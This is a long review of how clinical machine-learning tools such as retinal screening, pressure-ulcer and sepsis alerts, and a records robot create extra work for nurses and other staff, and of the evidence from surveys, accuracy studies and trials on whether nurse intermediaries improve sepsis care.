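In Thailand, the extra work began before the software had given any result. The country has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes, who can go blind from damage to the retina, and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who can take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed a deep learning system that could in principle give a result in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11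 clinics that were trying the system.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, but nurses often worked in bad light and scanned dozens of patients an hour. They spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures. If that failed, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the scan looked healthy. Slow internet caused further delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

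When the system worked, it sped up screening, and Beede described one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own as "unstoppable" with it. Beede and colleagues also report that several nurses were frustrated that doctors dismissed their readings, and expected the software to back them up. "They don't believe us," one said. At Duke, by contrast, nurses used their own credibility to get physicians to take a tool seriously.

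Google's researchers changed the procedure in response to what they saw. The original protocol automatically referred every patient whose images were unreadable. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review those images alongside the patient's medical records, which spared some patients an unnecessary trip but gave the specialists more work. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later evaluation in the Thai national screening programme, reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Regional retina specialists read every image a second time as a safety measure, so patients did not depend on the software alone.

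Software that accepts more pictures would save nurses retakes, but someone may then have to notice when it has graded a picture that a person could not read. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, published in 2025, covers newer software at a community health centre in Moga, India. The software accepted images of 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of the eyes unreadable, including 21 with a cataract, and the software rejected none of those 21.

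### Upkeep by technical and clerical staff

All these tools need someone to look after their data. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reviews 22 studies that followed machine learning tools over time. In one study, a hospital changed its test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, while introducing a warning system for deteriorating patients. The new test had a different sensitivity, so its results no longer matched the scale the model used. A change like this is easy to miss, because results keep arriving and look normal to anyone who doesn't know how the model uses them.

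At Erasmus MC, the technical staff updated DRAAI five times during the pilot. The first came overnight, after nurses complained on the first day that the screen did not properly show which patients had a care plan. Later updates added a page explaining the predictors, slightly lowered the alert threshold, and introduced predictors that nurses had suggested, such as oxygen therapy. The last update dealt with patients who already had an ulcer, whom the model had kept scoring for risk.

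It also changed what a green tick meant. The tick had appeared as soon as a nurse created a care plan, but the team found that some plans contained no preventive measures. After the update, the tick appeared only if the plan included at least some prevention. If no one had checked how nurses used the screen, the hospital could have kept counting plans without any prevention as responses to the alert.

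The Erasmus team spent about 1,455 minutes, or 24 hours, on meetings, ward visits and teaching. Duke spent 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, but the Erasmus figure excludes preparation and presumably also the data scientists' reprogramming. Most wards held their stand-up meetings at the same time, and the staff teaching the nurses could not attend them all, so the team had to introduce DRAAI one ward at a time.

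In *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, Alastalo and Lehto studied a much simpler tool, a software robot in a Finnish public body that runs primary healthcare. Every Sunday, the robot emailed staff who had left errors or gaps in patients' records. State funding depends partly on these records. The researchers sat in on more than 70 weekly meetings of the body's data team over two and a half years and held 15 interviews. The team was made up of about ten women with backgrounds in nursing and office work. Managers hoped the robot would lighten the workload of this team and of the "main users", nurses and secretaries who help colleagues with the record system.

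Both groups ended up doing extra work for the robot. It sometimes stopped sending emails, for example because a certificate on the mail server had expired or was faulty. Staff got no alert when this happened, so the team's supervisor had to check by hand, and one failure went unnoticed for weeks while she was on holiday. During these outages, staff sent the reminders themselves and answered colleagues who asked why the robot's emails had stopped.

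The robot created work for staff even when it ran properly. The organisation interpreted data protection law to mean that a robot supplied by an outside company could not handle patients' identities, so the robot's emails could not link to the faulty entry. Staff had to find the error on a separate list and then open the patient's record. Many asked a main user for help, and one main user felt like the "robot's robot".

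The main users also lacked authority over the people whose errors they were following up. One described a head physician who refused to correct his own entries or learn how to. The supervisor eventually wrote a stern letter in the robot's name and asked a senior manager to approve it. According to Alastalo and Lehto, the number of errors did not fall significantly. The supervisor still thought the robot had some value as publicity for accurate recording, and the organisation kept using it partly because it had already paid for it.

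### Physicians who repair a record system

The extra work sometimes falls to physicians. For *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, Ruckenstein held four workshops in March 2023 with 25 physicians who used Apotti, a record system for health and social services in the Helsinki region. Apotti runs on software from the American company Epic and had gone live at its first hospital more than four years before the workshops.

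The physicians spent much of their effort piecing together what had happened to a patient. Apotti broke the record into small entries they had to open one by one, and one physician complained that a nappy change looked the same as a cardiologist's instructions. They also rearranged the system for each other. One hid most of the twenty tabs on the screen because colleagues used only four, and hoped the next update would not undo the change.

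They could ask for permanent improvements, but one physician said a reply could take a year. A colleague's unit had submitted a batch of proposals two years earlier, and one was adopted, a change that automatically filled in a location code on death certificates. Support staff often answered that they could not fix a problem because it was part of Epic's software. Ruckenstein calls the small fixes that remained possible "cosmetic repair".

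These physicians were volunteers, and 18 of the 24 whose attitudes were recorded had a negative view of Apotti beforehand. Ruckenstein tried to recruit supporters, but many promised to come and then didn't. The discontent extended beyond the workshops. In a 2021 survey that Ruckenstein cites, fewer than 10% of physicians in the region agreed that information systems helped to improve the quality of care, down from 44% before Apotti.

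### A scheduling tool still in development

The tools described so far were all in use, at least as pilots. For *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025) watched developers at a Canadian hospital design a tool to schedule operations. It was meant to predict how long each operation would take, warn of those likely to overrun and apply the hospital's priority rules. They attended 23 design and coordination meetings, shadowed the scheduling clerks for 82 hours and held 56 interviews.

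Surgeons and the project's sponsors told the developers how they imagined scheduling worked, and the clerks and nurses had no part in the design. "They just fill the slots," one surgeon said of the clerks. In practice, clerks deciphered surgeons' shorthand, tracked down missing information and judged from notes and recent cancellations whether a patient was really ready for surgery. They knew which surgeons overbooked and which finished early. If they had to cancel an operation, they considered which patients had travelled a long way or arranged childcare.

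The design left out much of this knowledge. It gave priority to patients whose surgery the hospital had already cancelled, but counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. One clerk remembered a patient who had chartered a plane to get to the hospital, had his operation cancelled and did not qualify for priority. The records used to train the model were also inaccurate in places. Surgeons sometimes entered the code for a shorter operation because it got them the equipment they wanted, and some specialties left preparation or anaesthesia out of the recorded time. A model trained on such records may learn these distortions, whereas a clerk who knows that a certain surgeon's "2.5 hours" means at least 3.5 can allow for the difference.

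Bhardwaj and Faraj argue that early choices like these exclude ethical considerations from the system before anyone has properly discussed them. They give less weight to the consistency and transparency that the surgeons and managers wanted. A clerk's unwritten judgment about whose cancellation matters most can be kind, but patients cannot see or challenge it, and another clerk might decide differently. A study of the design stage also cannot show what clerks would do with the finished tool. They might lose their discretion or quietly work around the schedule, much as Duke's nurses added a chart review that nobody had planned.

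### What recurs, what differs and where care suffered

Every tool in use lacked something that people had to make up for, such as a baseline blood result, a readable picture or a link to the error. Reinmund and colleagues include "additional labor" among the 11 recurring problems in their classification, but their review draws on the Duke and Thai studies, so it is not independent confirmation. Researchers may also be more likely to write about a tool that causes trouble than about one that staff barely notice.

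The need to persuade a superior is less common. Staff had to do this at Duke and with the Finnish robot because they needed physicians to do something they could not do themselves. It mattered much less at Erasmus MC, where nurses could act on the alert directly. A hospital could therefore predict some of this work before buying a tool by asking whether the person who receives the output is allowed to act on it.

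The studies also differ on whether repair work fades. At Erasmus MC, nurses' questions about whether to trust DRAAI dominated the first stand-up meetings, but by the second week the discussion had moved on to prevention. Most of the Finnish robot's breakdowns came early, but the requests for help continued. Apotti's users were still repairing it more than four years after its launch. One likely reason for the difference is that the Erasmus team could change DRAAI overnight, while Apotti's support staff could not change Epic's product at all. But the Erasmus pilot lasted only eight weeks on each ward's own timetable and had the developers' close attention, so it would not have revealed later problems.

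Little evidence shows that the extra work harmed care. The Finnish robot's failures did not affect treatment. Reinmund and colleagues cite a tool that generated patients' medical histories, but clinicians rarely saw the histories because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. Those patients lost whatever benefit the tool offered, but they may have been no worse off than before. The effect on patients was more direct in Thailand, where they waited longer at the clinic or gave up another day to see a specialist they might not have needed.

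The most serious allegation is that Apotti compromised patient safety. One physician strongly suspected that it had done so in some situations, and another was sure that it had done so often, citing difficulties with prescribing. Ruckenstein's workshops collected physicians' experiences, and establishing whether anyone was harmed would require incident reports or patient records.

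## What nurses report: case accounts and surveys

Two American nurses have publicly described how a sepsis alert led to an order they thought was wrong for their patient. One refused to carry it out and the other complied.

### Fluids for a dialysis patient

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis while Hart was still listening to the ambulance report. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

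When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Fluids are a standard treatment for sepsis because it makes blood vessels widen and leak, which lowers blood pressure. Healthy kidneys later remove the excess, but hers could not keep up, so fluid from a large, fast dose might have ended up in her lungs. Hart explained this to the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, but he refused.

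A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that could raise the patient's blood pressure without the extra fluid. In Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), based on Associated Press reporting, the physician's intervention instead led to a slow infusion of fluids. In both accounts, the patient avoided the large, fast dose. The hospital declined to comment on the case.

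Neither account reports whether the woman had sepsis. She may well have, since low blood pressure is one of its signs and dialysis catheters are a common route for infection. Hart's recorded objection was to the fluids. If the woman had sepsis, the alert was correct and the mistake was in a protocol that prescribed the same treatment for every flagged patient. A study of the model's accuracy would then have counted the alert as a success.

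### A blood test for a patient with leukaemia

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of the report in Becker's Hospital Review, she was sure the algorithm had not taken the leukaemia into account. She said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she wrongly overrode the alert. So she drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

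UC Davis disputed her description of the rules. It told the Journal that the protocol was a recommendation, that nurses who disagreed with an alert should use their judgment and contact the physician, and that it disciplined nobody for an override unless it was "blatantly against standards of care". Both descriptions could be sincere, because managers may regard a protocol as advice while nurses experience it as a rule, especially if departing from it means phoning a physician to justify it.

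The negative test is weak evidence that Beebe should have been free to skip it. Most patients flagged by a sepsis model do not have sepsis, so most of the tests will be negative even if testing every flagged patient is worthwhile. People with leukaemia are also prone to serious infections, which is a reason to test them.

Beebe also criticised BioButton, a chest sensor that her hospital, UC Davis, tried out on a bone marrow transplant unit. She told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients faster than the device did. The hospital dropped it after the pilot because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

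### Time, information and authority

Both nurses knew something about the patient that they thought the alert had missed. Hart also had time to examine his patient before any fluids went in, but he had no authority over the protocol. He could refuse to give the fluids himself, but the charge nurse could have asked someone else, and the plan changed because a physician happened to be within earshot. Beebe believed she needed a physician's approval and risked punishment, so her doubts did not affect what happened to the patient. To stop an error, a nurse needs enough time to check the patient, information that the alert leaves out, and either the authority to act on it or quick access to someone who has that authority.

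Duke's workflow avoided part of this problem because an alert led to a conversation with a physician before anyone started treatment. In Nevada, the protocol turned the alert into an order first, and a nurse who disagreed had to get it reversed.

Nurses can run short of time even when they are free to use their judgment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Hwang (2024), in *Risky Business*, that he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts. He had to call the attending physician, and both of them then had to write a report. Mitchell estimated to Scientific American that about half the alerts were false. That would be a low share of false alerts for a sepsis model, so his complaint is probably as much about the work each alert creates as about accuracy. Kaiser said it tests and monitors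 its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

### What surveys of nurses measure

National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and Becker's Hospital Review describes the results alongside Beebe's case. Of the nurses surveyed, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Within that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The last two groups make up about 160 nurses, or 16% of the whole sample, who could not override it on their own.

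National Nurses United ran a larger survey between 18 January and 4 March 2024, with more than 2,300 responses. It reports that 60% did not trust their employer to introduce AI "with patient safety as the first priority". The question was about trust in the employer, so even a nurse who thought the software was excellent could have answered this way. Half the nurses said their employer used software to rate how sick patients were and how much nursing they would need, and 69% of those nurses said the ratings did not match their own assessments. Where hospitals used scores to predict outcomes or complications, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their judgment, though they may still have been free to disregard it.

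The union surveyed its members while it was campaigning against hospitals' use of AI and protesting over staffing, so nurses with complaints had more reason to respond. Many of the other surveys have commercial sponsors. The consultancy McKinsey, which advises hospitals on redesigning work, published its results in *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* (2026). Elsevier, a publisher that sells clinical reference tools, summarised its survey in *What nurses need from AI now*, and TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* describes that survey's sample. The staffing company AMN Healthcare published the *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* (2025). The nursing website Nurse.org reported its survey in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026) without giving the number of respondents.

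| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMN Healthcare, 2025 | Nurses familiar with AI in healthcare | Top three concerns about AI | 45% chose patient safety, 25% false notifications |
| Nurse.org, 2026 | Nurses, number not given | Do you trust AI tools to support safe patient care where you work? | 22% yes, 39% unsure |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 521 frontline US nurses | Can AI help improve patient care? | More than 80% said at least somewhat |
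| Elsevier, 2026 | 692 nurses in an international survey | Do you trust AI tools? | 42% yes |

The questions in the table are paraphrased, apart from AMN Healthcare's, which is shortened. The results are less contradictory than they look, because McKinsey asked what AI could do, while Nurse.org asked about the tools nurses have now. A nurse can be hopeful about AI and still distrust the tools on the ward. Even in McKinsey's survey, the accuracy of AI's output was the most common concern, and McKinsey's *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing* reports that 54% said evidence of better quality and safety would help ease their concerns.

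In the Nurse.org survey, 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who did not use it. Using AI may have increased nurses' trust in it, or nurses who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try it.

These surveys provide little information about sepsis alerts because "AI" covers many other tools. eMarketer's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* describes a 2026 survey of 2,240 US nurses by Incredible Health, a nurse recruitment company. Of the nurses surveyed, 44% used AI, but only 13% used it for clinical decision support. Chatbots such as ChatGPT were the most common type of tool. Nurse.org found that 15% of intensive care nurses and 18% of emergency nurses had used AI or automated tools at work in the past 30 days. Some of the others may have received automated alerts without thinking of this as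 using AI.

### How accurate Epic's sepsis model is

Beebe's sepsis alerts came from the hospital's Epic record system, according to Hwang. Epic's sepsis model may be the most widely used machine learning model in healthcare. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the developer of the model in Hart's case as unknown.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on adults admitted to their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it produced alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Its PPV was 12%. Its area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, and 0.5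 is no better than guessing. Epic's own documents had given values of 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team assessing many patients, and that physicians and nurses would need a higher one. But the model already missed two thirds of sepsis patients at the low threshold, and would have missed more at a higher one. Epic acknowledged this trade-off and said that catching more patients would require "extra work from the health system". Its defence therefore depended partly on hospitals having staff to sort the alerts. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

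A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults found that the model's apparent accuracy depended on when the researchers measured it. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that accuracy was 87% across the whole hospital stay, 62% before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up clinicians' suspicions from the record, which fits the account of the Duke physician who expected a call an hour after ordering cultures. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded that studies in working hospitals had found fewer sepsis deaths and faster antibiotic treatment. Those results depend on how staff responded to the alerts as well as on the model.

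An analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also found that the model's first version did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer. This gives some support to Beebe's complaint, but it doesn't show whether her patient's alert was wrong.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis patients, its PPV was 13% to 26%, roughly double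 the original's. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

Mass General Brigham ran the second version silently, so its alerts could not influence clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that at a threshold catching 82% of sepsis patients, about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis (a PPV of 11%). The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first lactate order. This drop is much smaller than the first version's, but some of the warnings still come after a clinician has become concerned.

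Wong and colleagues suggest that team huddles or checks by bedside nurses could help separate true alerts from false ones. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

### Correct and mistaken overrides

At a PPV of 20%, a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking at the patient would be right four times out of five, but would also dismiss every correct sepsis alert. Nurses who remember many false alerts may therefore be reporting accurately, but their reports are weak evidence of how well they can tell false alerts from true ones.

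Suppose two nurses each receive 100 sepsis alerts, of which 20 are correct, and each rightly dismisses 60 of the 80 false ones. One nurse also dismisses one correct alert, and the other dismisses ten. Both could give a reporter the same number of stories about catching the software's mistakes. Finding out which nurse was more accurate would require a record of what each did after every alert and which patients turned out to have sepsis.

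Case accounts and opinion surveys cannot show how often nurses catch errors or how often they overrule a correct alert. Published cases also tend to favour the nurse. A nurse who dismissed a correct alert has little reason to tell a journalist or a union, and may never learn of the mistake if the patient gets worse on another ward. Nurses can also make the opposite mistake and follow an alert that is wrong. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse who trains others and is an officer of National Nurses United, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

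Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, tried to study both over-trust in AI and resistance to it among 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. They classed 27% as over-trusting, 41% as balanced and 32% as resistant. However, they based these groups on measures of strain and working conditions, such as alert fatigue, sleep problems and whether nurses felt safe speaking up, rather than on the nurses' answers about trust. Nurses with more alert fatigue reported a stronger intention to override alerts.

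In one survey question, researchers asked nurses how likely they were to dismiss an alert that flagged a stable patient as high-risk. A nurse who answered "very likely" might be avoiding a needless test or ignoring an early warning, depending on what happened to the patient next. The scenario didn't include that outcome, and the researchers had no logs of real overrides to compare with the answers.

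## Outcome studies of alerts with and without a nurse intermediary

Most trials of hospital alerts compare an alert with no alert. To learn what a nurse intermediary adds, researchers would have to use the same alert and vary who receives it. A large trial in New York did this, but its investigators do not appear to have published the results. The other evidence comes from hospitals with different software, staff and patients, and much of it covers only accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of emergency sepsis alerts measured clinical outcomes.

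Effects on survival are hard to detect. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 8% to 7%. Several of the trials below had only a few hundred patients per group, so they could show whether an alert changed treatment but could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths.

### Pop-ups for bedside nurses

Before Sepsis Watch, Duke used an alert based on the National Early Warning Score, which compares a few measurements, such as pulse and blood pressure, with normal ranges. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* compares 42,402 patients admitted to an academic and a community hospital in the year before the alert was introduced with 42,920 admitted in a year afterward. After adjustment, the rate of death or transfer to intensive care was 6% lower at the academic hospital and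 10% lower at the community hospital, but both differences could have been due to chance.

The alert went off 175,357 times. Only 2.2% of alerts at the academic hospital came in the 12 hours before a death or transfer, compared with 7.4% at the community hospital. The study concluded that front-line nurses generally ignored the alerts.

Duke's earlier alert already went to a nurse. If all the alerts came in the year after launch, the two hospitals averaged about 480 a day, whereas Sepsis Watch flagged about 21 patients a day in one emergency department. When Duke switched to Sepsis Watch, it changed the model, the number of alerts, which nurse received them and the duty to phone a physician all at once, so its experience is a poor comparison of alerts with and without a nurse.

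Another trial tested alerts meant to teach nurses about sepsis. According to *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention*, the alert appeared more than 30,000 times, but staff viewed the lesson only 30 times, and delays to antibiotics did not fall. Sending alerts to nurses achieves little if they have no time or reason to respond.

### Messages sent straight to physicians

A trial in a medical intensive care unit randomised 442 patients who showed signs of inflammation. For half, software notified the physician as soon as the signs appeared, without recommending any treatment. The notifications had no effect on treatment. Staff in intensive care already watch patients closely, so physicians may have learned little from a message about a fast pulse or a fever.

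Reminders about unfinished treatment worked better. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues enrolled 3,269 patients after a clinician had agreed that sepsis was likely. Software then tracked the three-hour sepsis bundle and paged the responsible clinicians if anything was still missing within an hour of its deadline. The hospital switched the pages on or off every seven days, which makes the groups similar but is weaker than randomisation because staff can tell whether the pages are on.

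The main analysis covered the 1,377 patients who had something missing. Clinicians ordered the whole bundle on time for 29.6% of patients with pages and 21.1% without. Staff delivered it on time to 22.7% with pages and 17.1% without, or about one extra patient for every 18 in the paged group. Mortality was almost the same, at 8.4% with pages and 8.3% without, but the trial was too small to determine whether paging affected it.

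These pages automated part of the work of Duke's nurses, who tracked treatment and phoned about missing items. A hospital can therefore get some benefit from follow-up without a nurse intermediary. But more than three quarters of the paged patients still did not receive the full bundle on time. In the paged group, 198 patients had complete orders on time, and 152 had complete treatment on time. Follow-up calls to bedside nurses, like those at Duke, address this gap between orders and treatment.

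### Rapid response nurses in randomised trials

Researchers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis found that sending deterioration alerts to ward nurses did not improve patients' outcomes. They then tried sending the alerts to a rapid response nurse who had no other clinical duties. *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports the trial, which randomised 571 patients on eight medical wards. For 286 of them, the nurse received the alert on a mobile phone and had to respond within 20 minutes. The software hid the alerts for the other 285.

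The results were disappointing for anyone who expects an intermediary to save lives:

- 17.8% of patients in the alert group went to intensive care, against 18.2% in the control group.
- 7.3% died in hospital, against 7.7%.
- The average stay was 8.4 days, against 9.4, a difference that was statistically significant.
- 32.2% had new antibiotics within 24 hours, against 42.5%.

The lower use of antibiotics is odd. It may be due to chance, since the researchers compared many treatments, or the nurses' assessments may have led physicians to look for causes other than infection.

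Care in the trial's two groups differed less than the design suggests. The rapid response nurse called the physician for about 28.7% of patients in the alert group, but also for about 19.6% of the control group, because ward staff could summon the team themselves. If the benefit comes from these calls, any effect on the whole alert group would be very small, since only about nine more patients in every 100 had one. Ward nurses' calls to the rapid response team had also risen from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012, so usual care already included much of what the trial was testing.

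Kollef and colleagues had enough patients to detect a fall in intensive care transfers from 20% to 12%, which is a large effect to expect from a phone alert. They also doubted that transfers were a good measure, because an early move to intensive care may be the right response to an alert.

Stanford ran a similar trial of a sepsis alert on its medical and surgical wards. Every alert went to a "crisis nurse", trained in intensive care, who circulated through the hospital, so the trial did not test alerts without an intermediary. Physicians on the medical teams got the same text message. Surgical teams opted out, so only the nurse received alerts about their patients. The nurse was supposed to go to the bedside, discuss the patient with the physician and organise whatever was needed. If the physician was unavailable, the nurse could order blood cultures and a repeat lactate test.

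The trial randomised 1,123 patients. Physicians ordered new antibiotics within three hours for 35% of patients with a live alert and 37% of those with a silent one. In the live-alert group 6.2% of patients died, compared with 6.8% in the silent-alert group. The results were similar even though the alert was unusually accurate. Researchers who reviewed a sample of charts judged 61% of the alerts correct.

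About two thirds of the patients were already taking antibiotics when the alert arrived, and physicians often said they had already diagnosed sepsis. Of 26 physicians whose patients had confirmed severe sepsis, only two gave the volume of fluid the protocol recommended. The others' most common reason was fear of overloading the patient, the same worry that made Adam Hart refuse in Nevada. The trial was planned for 3,000 patients, but a hospital committee stopped it early to give everyone the alert.

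The two trials show that a skilled nurse who receives an alert promptly and has instructions to act on it may still make little difference where physicians and ward staff already recognise most of the patients. Neither trial shows that nurse intermediaries are useless.

### Nurses who decide whether to call

At launch, Duke's nurses had to call about every high-risk patient. The University of California San Diego gave its nurses more discretion. Its deep learning model, COMPOSER, alerted emergency department nurses, who decided whether to tell a physician. The designers chose nurses because they open patients' records often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see the alert only after opening that patient's chart.

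*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments before the model's launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts per month. Nurses answered about 55% of alerts by saying they would notify a physician immediately, and closed only 5.9% without responding. This workload was very different from that of Duke's earlier pop-up.

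Mortality fell from 10.3% before COMPOSER's launch to 9.5% after it. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period predicted that mortality would have been 11.4% without the tool (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The gap between the predicted and actual rates corresponds to about 22 lives, but more than half of it depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals. All the university's emergency departments had adopted the tool, so there was no comparison group from the same months.

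Boussina and colleagues suggest the nurses' calls as a plausible explanation. In their example, an 80-year-old man with sepsis would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics if the nurse answered "will notify", and 14.5 hours if the nurse answered "no infection suspected". Because every patient in this analysis had sepsis, the second answer was wrong, or at least premature. The comparison gives a rare indication of how much a wrong dismissal might delay treatment.

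The same analysis weakens the case for the calls, though. Patients whose nurses said treatment was already in progress got antibiotics almost as early as those whose nurses promised to notify a physician, with estimates less than an hour apart. Both groups may have been treated quickly because their sepsis was easy to recognize. When a nurse suspects no infection, a physician would often have found the patient puzzling too.

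At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, nurses at a remote centre reviewed each deterioration alert and called a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and worked out a plan with the physician. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020, Escobar and colleagues reported results from 19 hospitals that started the programme at different times. Among hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, they compared 15,487 after the programme began with 28,462 that had no alert in place. After adjustment, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme.

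This study is the best evidence in favour of nurses who screen alerts, because it is large and its staggered start makes a general trend a less likely explanation. But the hospitals did not start in random order. The programme also introduced the model, the remote nurses and a standard response together, so the 16% can't be attributed to any one of them.

Other hospitals use remote nurses in the same way. Patient Safety Solutions describes a team of 20 critical care nurses who watched alerts around the clock and briefly reviewed the patient's record before calling the bedside nurse. At first the nurses had to call about every alert, but the hospital later relaxed the rule, much as Duke did.

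### Meetings at the bedside and calls to pharmacists

The University of Pennsylvania's three hospitals used a fixed rule that flagged patients when at least four of six signs were abnormal. Instead of relying on a phone call, the hospitals required the covering physician, usually a trainee, to meet the patient's nurse and a rapid response coordinator at the bedside within 30 minutes. In *Development, Implementation, and Impact of an Automated Early Warning and Response System*, Umscheid, Betesh and colleagues compared 595 patients flagged during a silent period in 2012, when staff did not receive the alerts, with 545 flagged in the same months of 2013.

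The full team met on time in more than 90% of cases. Antibiotic orders within three hours rose from 13% to 23% of patients, and lactate tests from 10% to 23%. Deaths fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The team thought the patient had sepsis in over a third of cases, and in more than 90% of those they said they had known before the alert, but orders still rose. As at Duke, having to discuss the patient may have mattered more than the warning. Alternatively, staff may have overstated what they already knew.

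A more recent study of a meeting between a nurse and a physician, by Gallo and colleagues, used a better design. It compared patients whose deterioration score was just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These patients are nearly the same apart from the alert and the meeting that follows, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to one or both. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that the programme reduced the share of patients who needed more intensive care by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the study cannot separate the effect of the meeting from that of the alert.

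The same review includes a trial by Scott and colleagues that randomized the order in which sites switched on a visible alert for septic shock. Early treatment rates were nearly the same, at 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it.

The intermediary can also be a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another 2026 review, describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis in which one group had a warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital, with a median of 24.1 days against 22.5. A pharmacist can speed up the release of a drug directly, whereas a nurse who phones a physician has to wait for the order. The trial didn't test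 the flag without the message to the pharmacist.

### Separating the nurse's response from the patient's condition

A hospital with good logs could compare alerts that nurses responded to quickly with alerts they ignored. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a collaboration with University Hospitals in Cleveland, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians follow the treatment process. This effect is hard to isolate because nurses and physicians both respond faster to patients who look ill.

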